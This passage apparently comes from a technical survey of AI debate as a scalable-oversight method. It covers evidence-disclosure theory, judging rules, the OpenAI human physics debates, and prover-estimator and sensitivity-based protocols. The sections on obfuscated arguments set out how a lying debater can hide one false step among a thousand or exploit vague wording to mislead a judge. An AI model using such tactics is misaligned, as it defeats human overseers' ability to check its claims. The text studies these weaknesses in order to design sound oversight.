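P(*X* = 1 | fact) / P(*X* = 0 | fact) = [P(*X* = 1) / P(*X* = 0)] × [P(fact | *X* = 1) / P(fact | *X* = 0)].

The last bracket is how many times likelier the fact is if the painting is genuine. Because the facts are independent given *X*, this ratio stays the same whatever else the judge has heard, so the judge can multiply the ratios together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If ev*ⱼ* is the logarithm of the ratio for fact *j*, and *p*₀ is the logarithm of the prior odds, then after *n* facts

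log-odds = *p*₀ + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + ev*ₙ*.

The *strength* of a fact is the absolute value of ev*ⱼ*. With natural logarithms, a fact of strength 0.5 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.65, and a fact of strength 2 by about 7.4. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, 1 means 73%, and −3 means 5%.

The facts therefore fall into two piles, one for each side, plus irrelevant facts with a strength of zero. Each debater reveals the strongest facts in their own pile first and turns to irrelevant ones when the pile is empty. Neither debater's best choice depends on what the other does, so the order of speaking makes no difference and *L* equals *H*. By Lemma 8, there is then only one optimal answer, the probability with log-odds

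*p*₀ + (the *N* strongest facts for) − (the *N* strongest facts against).

This is Corollary 12 in Kovařík and Carey's paper.

The debaters' task is easy only because the facts don't interact. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) analyzes the problem of deciding whether some selection of facts would raise a listener's belief above a given level. If each fact can change the meaning of the others, this problem is NP-complete, which means a speaker can check a proposed selection quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Real debaters may therefore fall well short of optimal play when facts interact, even if they know every fact.

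### Ten weak facts against two strong ones

Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Ten facts of strength 0.5 suggest that the painting is genuine, and two facts of strength 2 suggest a forgery. Together they give log-odds of 5 − 4 = 1, or a 73% chance that the painting is genuine. The question in this model is how likely that is, so 73% counts as the true answer.

| Arguments each | Evidence for | Evidence against | Log-odds | Belief in "genuine" | Debate error |
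|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 18% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 5% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% | 0.61 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 27% | 0.46 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 73% | 0 |

The judge would do better to skip the debate than to hear one to seven arguments from each side. Swapping the order of the speakers wouldn't expose the problem.

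The evidence that each side has left over explains the error. Let *R*↑ be the total strength of the unused facts for "genuine" and *R*↓ the total for "forgery". Then

correct log-odds − judge's log-odds = *R*↑ − *R*↓.

After each side has made two arguments, *R*↑ is 4 and *R*↓ is 0, so the judge's log-odds are too low by 4. If both sides had equal amounts of evidence left, the judge's log-odds would be correct, however large those amounts were.

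The debater arguing for "forgery" has nothing useful to say after the second turn, so it relies on irrelevant facts. If the judge could recognize and ban these, that debater would have to start revealing facts that support the other side. With six arguments each, the debaters would then reveal all twelve facts and leave the judge at 73%.

### Stopping early

If the debaters reveal their strongest facts first, the judge can sometimes tell who will win before the debate ends. When a debater's latest fact has strength *s* and the debater has *m* arguments left, those arguments can add at most *ms*. Kovařík and Carey point out that the judge can stop once the losing side can no longer move the judge's belief past the midpoint between the two answers.

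Suppose each debater has six arguments about the painting and must answer "genuine" (1) or "forgery" (0), so the midpoint is 50%. After one argument each, the log-odds are −1.5. The "genuine" debater could still add 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the debate must continue. After two each, the log-odds are −3 and that debater's remaining four arguments could add only 2, so the judge can stop and skip the last eight arguments. The full debate would have produced the same verdict, but that verdict is wrong, and in training it would reward the wrong debater.

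Kovařík and Carey also give a limit on the error for a judge who knows that at most *K* features matter. If *s* is the strength of the stronger of the two debaters' last facts, the correct log-odds should lie within *s*(*K* − 2*N*) of the judge's. This formula assumes that every argument revealed one of the *K* features. After each debater has made four arguments about the painting, it gives 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 2. The true gap is 3, and the formula's limit is too low because two of the eight arguments were irrelevant. Subtracting only the six relevant facts gives the correct limit, 0.5 × (12 − 6) = 3.

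### What the missing facts reveal

Four facts drawn at random from the twelve would raise the log-odds by 1/3 on average, but the four that the debaters pick lower them by 3. The judge in feature debate treats both cases the same way.

To allow for selection, the judge has to replace the probability of the fact with the probability that a debater would choose to show it, which depends on what else the debater could have shown. Suppose a machine has taken ten tests. A good machine passes each test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4, and a buyer thinks the two kinds are equally common. The seller shows the buyer three of the results, all passes.

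| What the buyer knows about the seller | Probability that the machine is good |
|---|---|
| Showed three tests picked at random | 89% |
| Could show only three tests, and picked passes | 55% |
| Could show all ten tests, and stopped after three passes | 0.4% |

In the second case, the buyer learns only that the machine passed at least three tests, which 83% of bad machines do. In the third, the buyer concludes that the machine failed the other seven, since the seller would have shown any further passes.

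The third case is an example of *unravelling*. A seller whose machine passed all ten tests will show all ten results. A buyer who sees only nine passes therefore concludes that the tenth result was a failure, so a seller with nine passes gains nothing by hiding the failure. The same reasoning then applies to a seller with eight passes, then seven, and so on.

Milgrom (1981) proves in *Good News and Bad News* that a seller who can hide data but not falsify it ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase. The seller can always report everything, so the buyer's estimate of a product's quality must be at least as high as it would be after a full report. But a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so they can't be too high for some products unless they are too low for others. Since they are never too low, they must equal the full-report estimate for every product.

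Milgrom notes that this requires a buyer who can in effect verify the seller's claim, "I have reported everything I know." A buyer who doesn't know how many tests the machine took can't tell whether three reported passes are all the results.

It also requires that the seller can disclose everything. Milgrom's second result covers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* observations. In the equilibrium he describes, the seller shows the *k* best, and the buyer infers that the others are no better than the worst one shown. If each result is either a pass or a failure, a buyer who sees three passes learns nothing about the other seven tests, which is why the buyer in the second row ends at 55%.

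### Does an opponent make up for a naive judge?

None of this needed a second debater. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) conclude that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows which variables are relevant and what the interested parties want. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize a related condition for full disclosure from the same work, which is that somebody must want the truth known, whatever it is.

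A debate about a yes/no question usually meets that condition, because the debater with the right answer wants the judge to know the facts. But this debater may not have enough turns to reveal them. Suppose the seller of the machine faces an opponent and each may show three tests. If the opponent can find only one failure to show, a judge who considers what the opponent left out knows that the machine passed the other nine tests and is 99% sure that it is good. A judge who counts only the four results shown is 73% sure. But if the two sides show three passes and three failures, the first judge learns only that the machine passed between three and seven tests and is 28% sure that it is good, close to the second judge's 23%.

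The same reasoning helps with the painting, though it can't settle whether it is genuine. After four arguments each, the "forgery" debater has used two turns on irrelevant facts, so the judge can conclude that this side has no relevant facts left. If the judge knows that there are twelve relevant facts, the six unheard ones must all favour "genuine", each with a strength of at most 0.5. The correct log-odds therefore lie between −2 and 1, so the probability that the painting is genuine is between 12% and 73%. The naive judge reports 12%, the lowest figure the evidence allows.

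### Two arguments about five facts

When debaters can't show everything, the judge has to decide in advance what to conclude from the evidence they choose. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study this problem in a model small enough to examine case by case. There are five *aspects*, each of which supports one of two debaters, and the right verdict goes to the side with at least three. This gives 32 possible cases, and a wrong verdict is equally bad in each. Debaters can't lie and can only reveal aspects that support their own side. The judge can hear only two arguments, but chooses who speaks and which pairs of arguments win.

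Suppose first that each debater reveals one aspect and the listener just counts them. Unless all five aspects support the same side, the count is one to one and the listener must guess. This gives the wrong verdict in 15 of the 32 states on average. The best rules do much better:

| Procedure | Rule | States judged wrongly, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, two arguments | Any two arguments win | 10 |
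| One speaker, two arguments | Two consecutive aspects win | 5 |
| One speaker, two arguments | Two from {1, 2, 3} or both of {4, 5} win | 4 |
| One argument each, at the same time | Best possible rule | 5 |
| One argument each, in turn | Best possible rule | 3 |

Under the third rule, a speaker who deserves to win always can. If three aspects support the speaker, either at least two of them are in {1, 2, 3} or two are in {4, 5}. The rule fails only in the four states where exactly two aspects support the speaker and those two form a winning pair.

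In the best sequential rule, the second debater wins only with a particular reply:

| First debater reveals | Replies that beat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the first debater reveals aspect 1, the second must answer with aspect 2. Answering with aspect 3 loses, even though it contains just as much information, because the listener takes it as an admission that aspect 2 supports the first debater. If the first debater reveals aspect 3 instead, answering with aspect 1 also loses. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal procedure in their model has pairs like this, where neither argument is a good answer to the other. Such pairs would make no sense under the additive rule for independent evidence.

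People may already reason this way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent points out that it declined in Bangkok, and the student can reply with Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Of 38 students, half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. In another question, an expert had rated two television channels for each weekday. When the opponent cited Tuesday, 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday was a better reply than Thursday. The samples are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein ask for more research, but the answers fit the idea that skipping the obvious reply looks like a concession.

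A natural convention for replies can still work poorly. Suppose the listener requires an answer about a Far Eastern city to be another Far Eastern city, and likewise for the other cities. Under this rule the listener misjudges seven states, more than twice as many as under the best sequential rule. The listener also misjudges seven states in an equilibrium where each debater reveals the next favourable aspect on the list and the listener draws conclusions from the ones they skip. Drawing sensible conclusions from silence therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, which also depends on which replies everyone expects.

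As in bisection, it helps to let a debater make a claim about several facts at once. If the first debater names three supporting aspects and the second wins by showing that one of them is false, every verdict is correct and the listener checks only one aspect.

### Rewarding the side with more to choose from

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) generalizes the problem to any list of possible scenarios. Each scenario specifies which arguments each debater can make and which debater the judge would prefer to win. The judge knows how likely each scenario is but not which one is real. Before the debate, the judge publishes a rule that gives each debater's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. The debaters then each choose an argument at the same time. In the main version, each debater is equally likely to be the one who should win, and the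 rule's error is the probability that the wrong debater wins.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage tends to help or hurt productivity. Two economists on opposite sides must each supply four historical cases. The politician believes that one side has 32 cases to choose from and the other has 8. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from simply receiving the cases. But if the politician announces a preference for countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with more cases is more likely to be able to satisfy it, even though the criterion has nothing to do with wages.

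Heckett and Conitzer analyze two ways to build such rules at random:

- **Ranking.** The judge publishes a random ranking of everything that either debater could submit. The debater with the higher-ranked submission wins. If the right side has *w* options and the wrong side has *l*, the wrong side wins with probability *l*/(*w* + *l*).
- **Highlighting.** The judge highlights a small random share of the possible submissions for each side. A highlighted submission beats one that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted submissions, the judge tosses a coin beforehand and publishes which one wins.

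The ranking rule picks the wrong side far less often when each economist must submit more cases. If each submitted one case, the rule would be wrong 8/40 = 20% of the time. With four, each side chooses a set of cases. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32, but only 70 ways to choose four from 8, so the error rate falls to 0.2%.

Highlighting does better still. In the example, the judge highlights each set with a probability of about 0.0045. The right side then has about 160 highlighted sets on average, while the wrong side usually has none or very few. At least one of the right side's highlighted sets will almost certainly beat everything the wrong side can present. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind has an error of at most 0.0035%.

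But to find that winning set, the right side must know what the opponent has available. Debaters who know only their own options can still follow the ranking rule, since each submits their highest-ranked set. No other method can do much better in general. In some cases where one side has *m* options and the other *n*, every possible rule has an error of at least *n*/2*m*. The ranking rule's error is at most twice that.

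Both rules measure how many arguments a debater has, not how strong they are. If each debater about the painting submitted one relevant fact under the ranking rule, "genuine" would win with probability 10/12, or 83%. This is better than the result with the additive judge, who always sides with "forgery" after two arguments each. But if the two facts for "forgery" had a strength of 3 instead of 2, the probability of "genuine" given all the evidence would be only 27%, and "genuine" would still win 83% of the time under the ranking rule. A debater could also gain an advantage by splitting one fact into ten small ones. The rules therefore suit questions like the politician's, where the judge wants to know the number of cases.

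### How hard is it to find the best rule?

Heckett and Conitzer show that a computer can calculate the error of any given rule in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description. Deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, even if the debaters know each other's options. Polynomial time can still be long. In the minimum-wage example, the complete rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

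Drawing conclusions from a single speaker's evidence is hard too. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) study a receiver who announces which evidence will lead to acceptance. The receiver can get at least half the best possible score by ignoring the evidence and always giving the verdict that is right more often. Hoefer and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than half in every case unless NP-complete problems have a fast solution. This is a worst-case result, and the problem becomes easy under some conditions, such as when the speaker can prove any true statement.

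Adding an opponent can also change the judge's best rule for reaching a verdict. Hoefer and colleagues report that Glazer and Rubinstein proved that, with a single speaker, the judge never needs to randomize. There is also always an equilibrium in which the judge follows the best rule without committing to it in advance. Heckett and Conitzer found a case with two debaters where a rule that sometimes leaves the verdict to chance has an error of 5%, while every rule with fixed verdicts has an error of at least 5.6%.

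They assume throughout that the judge can commit to any rule, and suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. The assumption matters in practice because a person who has just read two arguments about wages may not be willing to decide by the number of letters in a country's name.

### When the judge starts with the wrong odds

All these judges know how likely each state of the world is before the debate. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge by replacing the true distribution of worlds, π, with a mistaken one, π̃. The judge still updates correctly, so the final belief is the *biased posterior mean*,

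f̃ = E_π̃[*f* | the revealed facts],

which weights the remaining worlds by the wrong probabilities.

To apply this to the painting, we can treat *X* as a feature of the world that nobody can reveal. Suppose that half of such paintings really are genuine, but the judge starts with log-odds of *b* instead of 0. After *n* arguments each, with *n* between 2 and 10, the judge's log-odds are

*b* − 4 + *n*/2.

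The belief in "genuine" is therefore above 50% only if *n* is greater than 8 − 2*b*. Each unit of bias against "genuine" adds two to the number of arguments each side needs.

| Judge's belief before the debate | *b* | After 4 arguments each | After 8 each | After 10 each | Arguments each for "genuine" to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 | 50% | 88% | 95% | 5 |
| 73% | 1 | 27% | 73% | 88% | 7 |
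| 50% (correct) | 0 | 12% | 50% | 73% | 9 |
| 38% | −0.5 | 8% | 38% | 62% | 10 |
| 12% | −2 | 2% | 12% | 27% | Never |

A judge who starts at 12% still thinks the painting is probably a forgery after hearing every fact. Proposition 9 doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the facts that debaters can reveal settle the answer. Here they only make one answer more likely, so the judge's initial bias never goes away. A bias towards "genuine" lets the right side win in a shorter debate, but it also leaves the judge too confident, at 95% instead of 73% in the first row.

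The judge may also be wrong about how strong the facts are. Suppose the judge starts at the correct 50% but gives each of the ten weak facts a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Each weak fact then adds 0.2 to the error in the log-odds. After all twelve facts, the log-odds are 3 − 4 = −1, which leaves the judge at 27%, the same probability that the judge who started at 12% reached.

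## What happens when no one can point to the flaw in an argument?

Bisection works only if the challenger knows which half of the dispute contains the mistake. But people often know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test shows the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A liar who says the number is prime can split the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false but has to guess which, and then guess again when the liar splits that range. Reaching a factor would take about a thousand correct guesses in a row.

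A judge might see through this trick, because finding a factor is obviously much harder than checking that the test is sound. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. They were more worried by what they had seen in debates about physics.

### The physics debates

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people playing the part of the AI systems. One debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics than they did. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

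At first the debaters could write whatever they liked. The dishonest ones dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and changed the subject. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer. So the researchers made the debaters break their arguments into short claims and continue with one disputed claim at a time, until the last one decided the debate.

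The liars then took advantage of vague wording. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the total displacement would, but the total doesn't increase. The liar could switch between the two meanings depending on which claim the opponent attacked.

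The remedy was cross-examination, which doubly-efficient debate also uses. The honest debater asks a copy of the liar, saved just after the liar made the claim, which meaning the liar intended. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater then attacks whichever claim the answer makes false or, if the answers vary, shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers proposed substitutes, such as questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

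In a 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes described another rule, under which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose which claim to pursue. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can win those points back by reaching it. A liar facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no flaw to find.

These rules don't help an honest debater who can't find the flaw. Barnes had this problem when she argued both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue the opposite from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The pressure seemed to be higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but couldn't say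 why.

The judge could compare the two arguments and prefer the simpler one about perpetual motion. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because they hoped debate would spare the judge from weighing two large arguments in a field the judge doesn't understand.

Barnes and Christiano later concluded that a liar could probably build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan that they had written and looked over several such arguments, but hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works.

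### One false step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim *F*, the liar picks a statement *A* that neither debater can judge better than by tossing a coin, then claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, it can't imply *F*, and if *A* is false, the first claim is false. (In logic, "*A* implies *F*" counts as true whenever *A* is false.)

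The liar can now split each claim again. To split a claim *G*, the liar picks another coin-toss statement *B* and makes these two claims:

- *B* implies *G*.
- If *B* implies *G*, then *G* is true.

If *G* is true, both claims are true. If *G* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument for a false *G* has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

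Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and all of them look equally suspicious. Each step is then 99.9% likely to be true, so a challenger who picks one will lose 999 times out of 1,000. Bisection is no better, because the challenger would have to guess which half contains the flaw ten times in a row, which also has about a 1-in-1,000 chance.

The judge could check some steps without the debaters' help. The table is for a judge who starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false step, and who checks steps at random.

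| Steps checked | Chance of finding the false step, if there is one | Belief that the argument is sound, if every checked step was true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.03% |
| 100 | 10% | 53% |
| 500 | 50% | 67% |
| 900 | 90% | 91% |

To become 90% confident, the judge has to check 889 steps, which is nearly the whole argument.

Honest arguments can be long too, so the judge can't simply distrust long arguments. A liar can claim that a long honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which is the same complaint an honest debater would make about a flawed one. Asking each side how likely each step is doesn't help much either, because both would say that any given step is almost certainly true. They disagree only about whether all 1,000 steps are true.

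Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust two kinds of argument, those short enough for random checks to find a flaw and robust ones, whose conclusions can be wrong only if many of their steps are. If the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument could be wrong only when at least 250 steps were false, a single random check would expose a wrong conclusion at least 25% of the time. Later protocols build on this idea.

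### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the second debater only has to say how likely each claim is. The debate goes like this:

1. The *prover* answers a yes/no question, and the *estimator* gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
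3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with the estimator's probability for it.
5. When the remaining claim is simple enough, a person decides whether it is true.

In bisection, the challenger has to find the error in the claimant's argument, whereas here the prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities. If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

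The payoffs depend on how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the subclaims. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The way of splitting the claim is *ρ-stable* if

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* · ε,

for every ε and however the mistakes go together. For example, suppose a drug works if most of three trials succeeded, and all three did. At least two of the results must be wrong to change the conclusion. If two are always wrong, chosen at random, each is wrong two thirds of the time, so *ρ* is 1.5. If a conclusion instead needs all of 1,000 steps, *ρ* is 1,000.

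Let *d* be the number of times the prover splits a claim. The prover first gets a prize of (1/*ρ*)^(*d*+1), multiplied by the probability that the estimator gives to the prover's answer. In each later round, the prover's average payoff is

(1/*ρ*)ᵏ × *s* × (new probability − old probability).

The old probability is the one the estimator gave the current claim, and the new probability is the one that follows from the subclaims. The number *s* is 1 if the prover called the old probability too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The exponent *k* starts at *d* and falls to 0 in the final round, where the new probability is the person's verdict, 0 or 1. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

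The table works this out for the drug, with *ρ* = 1.5 and *d* = 1. The drug works and the prover says so.

| Estimator's probabilities | Opening prize | Consistency round | Person's verdict | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 100%, each trial 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Drug 40%, each trial 100% | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Drug 40%, each trial 60% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The estimator saves 0.27 on the opening prize by saying 40%, but later loses 0.40. If it tells the truth about the trials, the two sets of probabilities contradict each other, and if it keeps lying, the person's verdict exposes the lie. The payoffs grow each round so that the estimator always loses more from a lie than it saved.

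Now suppose the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps, but *ρ* is still set to 1.5. If the argument is obfuscated, an honest estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 99.9%. These numbers are consistent, because exactly one step is false. The prover can pick a step and claim that 99.9% is too low, but it gains 0.001 if the step is true and loses 0.999 if it is false, which averages to zero.

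But if all 1,000 steps are true, a dishonest estimator can give exactly the same probabilities. The prover then gains only 0.001, instead of the 0.44 it should get for a right answer. The protocol therefore defeats sound but delicate arguments as well as obfuscated ones.

### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about these payoffs. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the splits are *ρ*-stable, the prover gets at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is. And for every strategy the prover might use, some estimator with moderately more computing power can limit the prover's average payoff to about

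(share of questions answered correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1).

If *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 3, a prover who is always right can get 1/256, while one who is right 70% of the time gets little more than 0.7/256. The second result holds even without stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest prover lose without helping a dishonest one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive an equilibrium from this, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds the best response. They suggest updating the estimator several times for each prover update during training. At equilibrium the prover is right with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a chosen error level, but the conditions are strict. To guarantee 95% accuracy with *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the prover must be able to answer the subclaims, and the splits must be stable, on all but about 0.004% of questions.

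The proof also leaves open whether training would find a good estimator. It shows that one exists by constructing it, but the construction repeatedly corrects probabilities that the prover could tell apart from the truth, which requires already knowing the truth. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion.

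The prover could repeatedly split 1,000 steps into halves, which keeps *q* at 2. Each split is then 2-stable, but after ten splits the reward for a right answer is only 1/2,048. The debaters would then need about as many debates to learn anything as they would if they challenged steps at random. The protocol saves work only if *ρ* is well below *q*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasize that if the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer even though both debaters know it is right. The team hopes that unstable arguments are mostly precise ones, such as mathematical proofs, which a computer could check instead. Debate could then handle conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Nobody has shown that important questions divide up this way. One researcher who praised the theory objected that the word "avoiding" in the paper's title was misleading.

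When the paper first appeared in June 2025, its main theorem contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined as authors of the July 2026 revision.

### Making the prover show that the argument is robust

Those three researchers also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) do without the estimator's probabilities:

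1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. These answers must lead to the prover's answer for the main claim, or the prover loses.
2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If the sensitivity is greater than an agreed limit *ρ*, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, and the debaters repeat the process with that subclaim.
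4. At the end, a person checks the last claim. The prover wins if the person agrees with the prover's answer.

The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Suppose a claim is true if at least 50 of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers are wrong, so checking one of them at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding an error. The sensitivity is the inverse of this chance, about 3.9.

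| Papers that the prover says support the claim | Wrong answers needed if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Chance that a random check finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

When some subclaims matter more than others, the challenger gives each a weight. Every set of mistakes that would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the challenger minimizes the sum of all the weights. That smallest sum is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call *fractional block sensitivity*. It equals the smallest *ρ* for which the split is *ρ*-stable. If the challenger picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, the chance of picking a wrong answer is at least 1/*ρ*.

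If the prover's first answer is wrong, the chance of reaching a wrong answer at every level is at least 1/*ρᵈ*. Suppose there are three levels, each with 99 subclaims of which the prover says 66 are true. A single debate catches a false claim at least once in 59 attempts on average, and 174 debates catch it at least 95% of the time. Each debate needs one human judgement, while the full argument contains 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Doubly-efficient debate would also need only one judgement, but the debaters would have to write out the whole argument.

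### What the simpler protocol improves

The new protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee is stronger in two ways. First, it holds for each question, while prover-estimator debate limits errors only on average over many questions. Second, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. An honest prover with a sufficiently robust argument always wins, and an honest challenger uses the same method against every prover, but in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues therefore expect the new protocol to be easier to train, but they report no experiments.

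They also prove that no protocol can do much better without knowing more about how people judge. Suppose that a checker can see the whole argument and has an honest challenger's help. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a checker who wants to be right with probability 1 − δ still needs at least

(1 − 2δ) · *ρᵈ*

human judgements. In the example with three levels, 95% reliability requires at least 53, compared with the protocol's 174.

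At a single level, no matter how a checker divides its attention among the 66 papers, some group of 17 gets at most 17/66 of it. If the mistakes are in that group, the checker will usually miss them.

This result makes the protocol *instance-optimal*, meaning that no other protocol could be dramatically more efficient, even on easy arguments. The bound applies to each argument separately and depends on that argument's own sensitivity, whereas an ordinary lower bound might come from one very hard question and not apply to easier ones. The theorem assumes a fixed way of splitting the argument, so a prover who finds a more robust one can still reduce the resources needed.

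Like doubly-efficient debate, the bound treats human judgement as a black box. It also assumes that the claims at the lowest level are all different, so that checking one reveals nothing about the others. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would have to use some structure in human judgement, though they don't know what that structure might be.

### What the person at the end has to get right

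Both protocols assume that the person's last decision is correct. If people make random mistakes in 1% of their judgements, an honest prover has an 83% chance of losing at least one of 174 debates, so the judge can't treat a single loss as proof of a lie. In the example, a false claim might lose only about 2.7% of its debates, compared with 1% for a true one. The judge would need many more debates and a good estimate of the human error rate to tell them apart.

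Prover-estimator debate is also vulnerable to such mistakes, because the final round has the largest payoff. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the reward for a right answer is 1/256, while the person's verdict can change the payoff by as much as 1. Occasional mistakes could make that reward very hard to detect.

Repeating debates doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. In the theorems, the right answer is whatever follows from people's judgements of the simplest claims, so a debater who exploits a shared misconception counts as honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such systematic errors as an open problem.

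People also have to judge whether the subclaims settle the larger claim. This often wasn't easy in the physics debates, although Li and colleagues assume it is. Barnes and colleagues found that liars often broke a question down in a misleading way and then made only true claims, so checking those claims one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

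## Would cooperating debaters inform the judge better than opposed ones?

The protocols so far reward each debater for defeating the other. This gives them a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but also to withhold facts that would help the other side. Three papers from 2026 examine whether AI systems would do better by working together. One covers combining what two models know, another learning how a judge decides, and the third settling a disagreement before the judge rules on it.

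### Two models that know different things

In feature debate, both debaters know every fact. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, considers models with different knowledge, such as one trained on medical texts and another on legal texts. Young asks how much better their joint answer can be than the best answer either could reach alone.

In this setup, every output is an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A model's knowledge limits its arrows to a *subspace*, such as a flat plane through the origin of three-dimensional space. Another arrow, *w*, has length 1 and points towards better answers. The judge scores an output by how far it reaches in the direction of *w*, so a model's best score is the length of the shadow that *w* casts on the model's subspace. This score is 1 if *w* lies inside the subspace and 0 if *w* is perpendicular to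 it.

*Principal angles* measure how much two subspaces differ. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. An angle of 0° means the models share a direction, and 90° means each has a direction the other lacks entirely.

Let *a* be the better model's score on its own. Let η be the length of the part of *w* that the two models can reach together but that is perpendicular to everything the better model knows. By Pythagoras' theorem, their best joint score is √(*a*² + η²), so debate adds

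Δ = √(*a*² + η²) − *a*.

For example, suppose there are three directions: one that both models have learned, a second that only model A has learned, and a third that only model B has learned. The best answer uses the second and third equally, so *w* = (0, 1/√2, 1/√2). Each model alone scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, and η is also 0.71. Together they score 1, so debate adds about 0.29.

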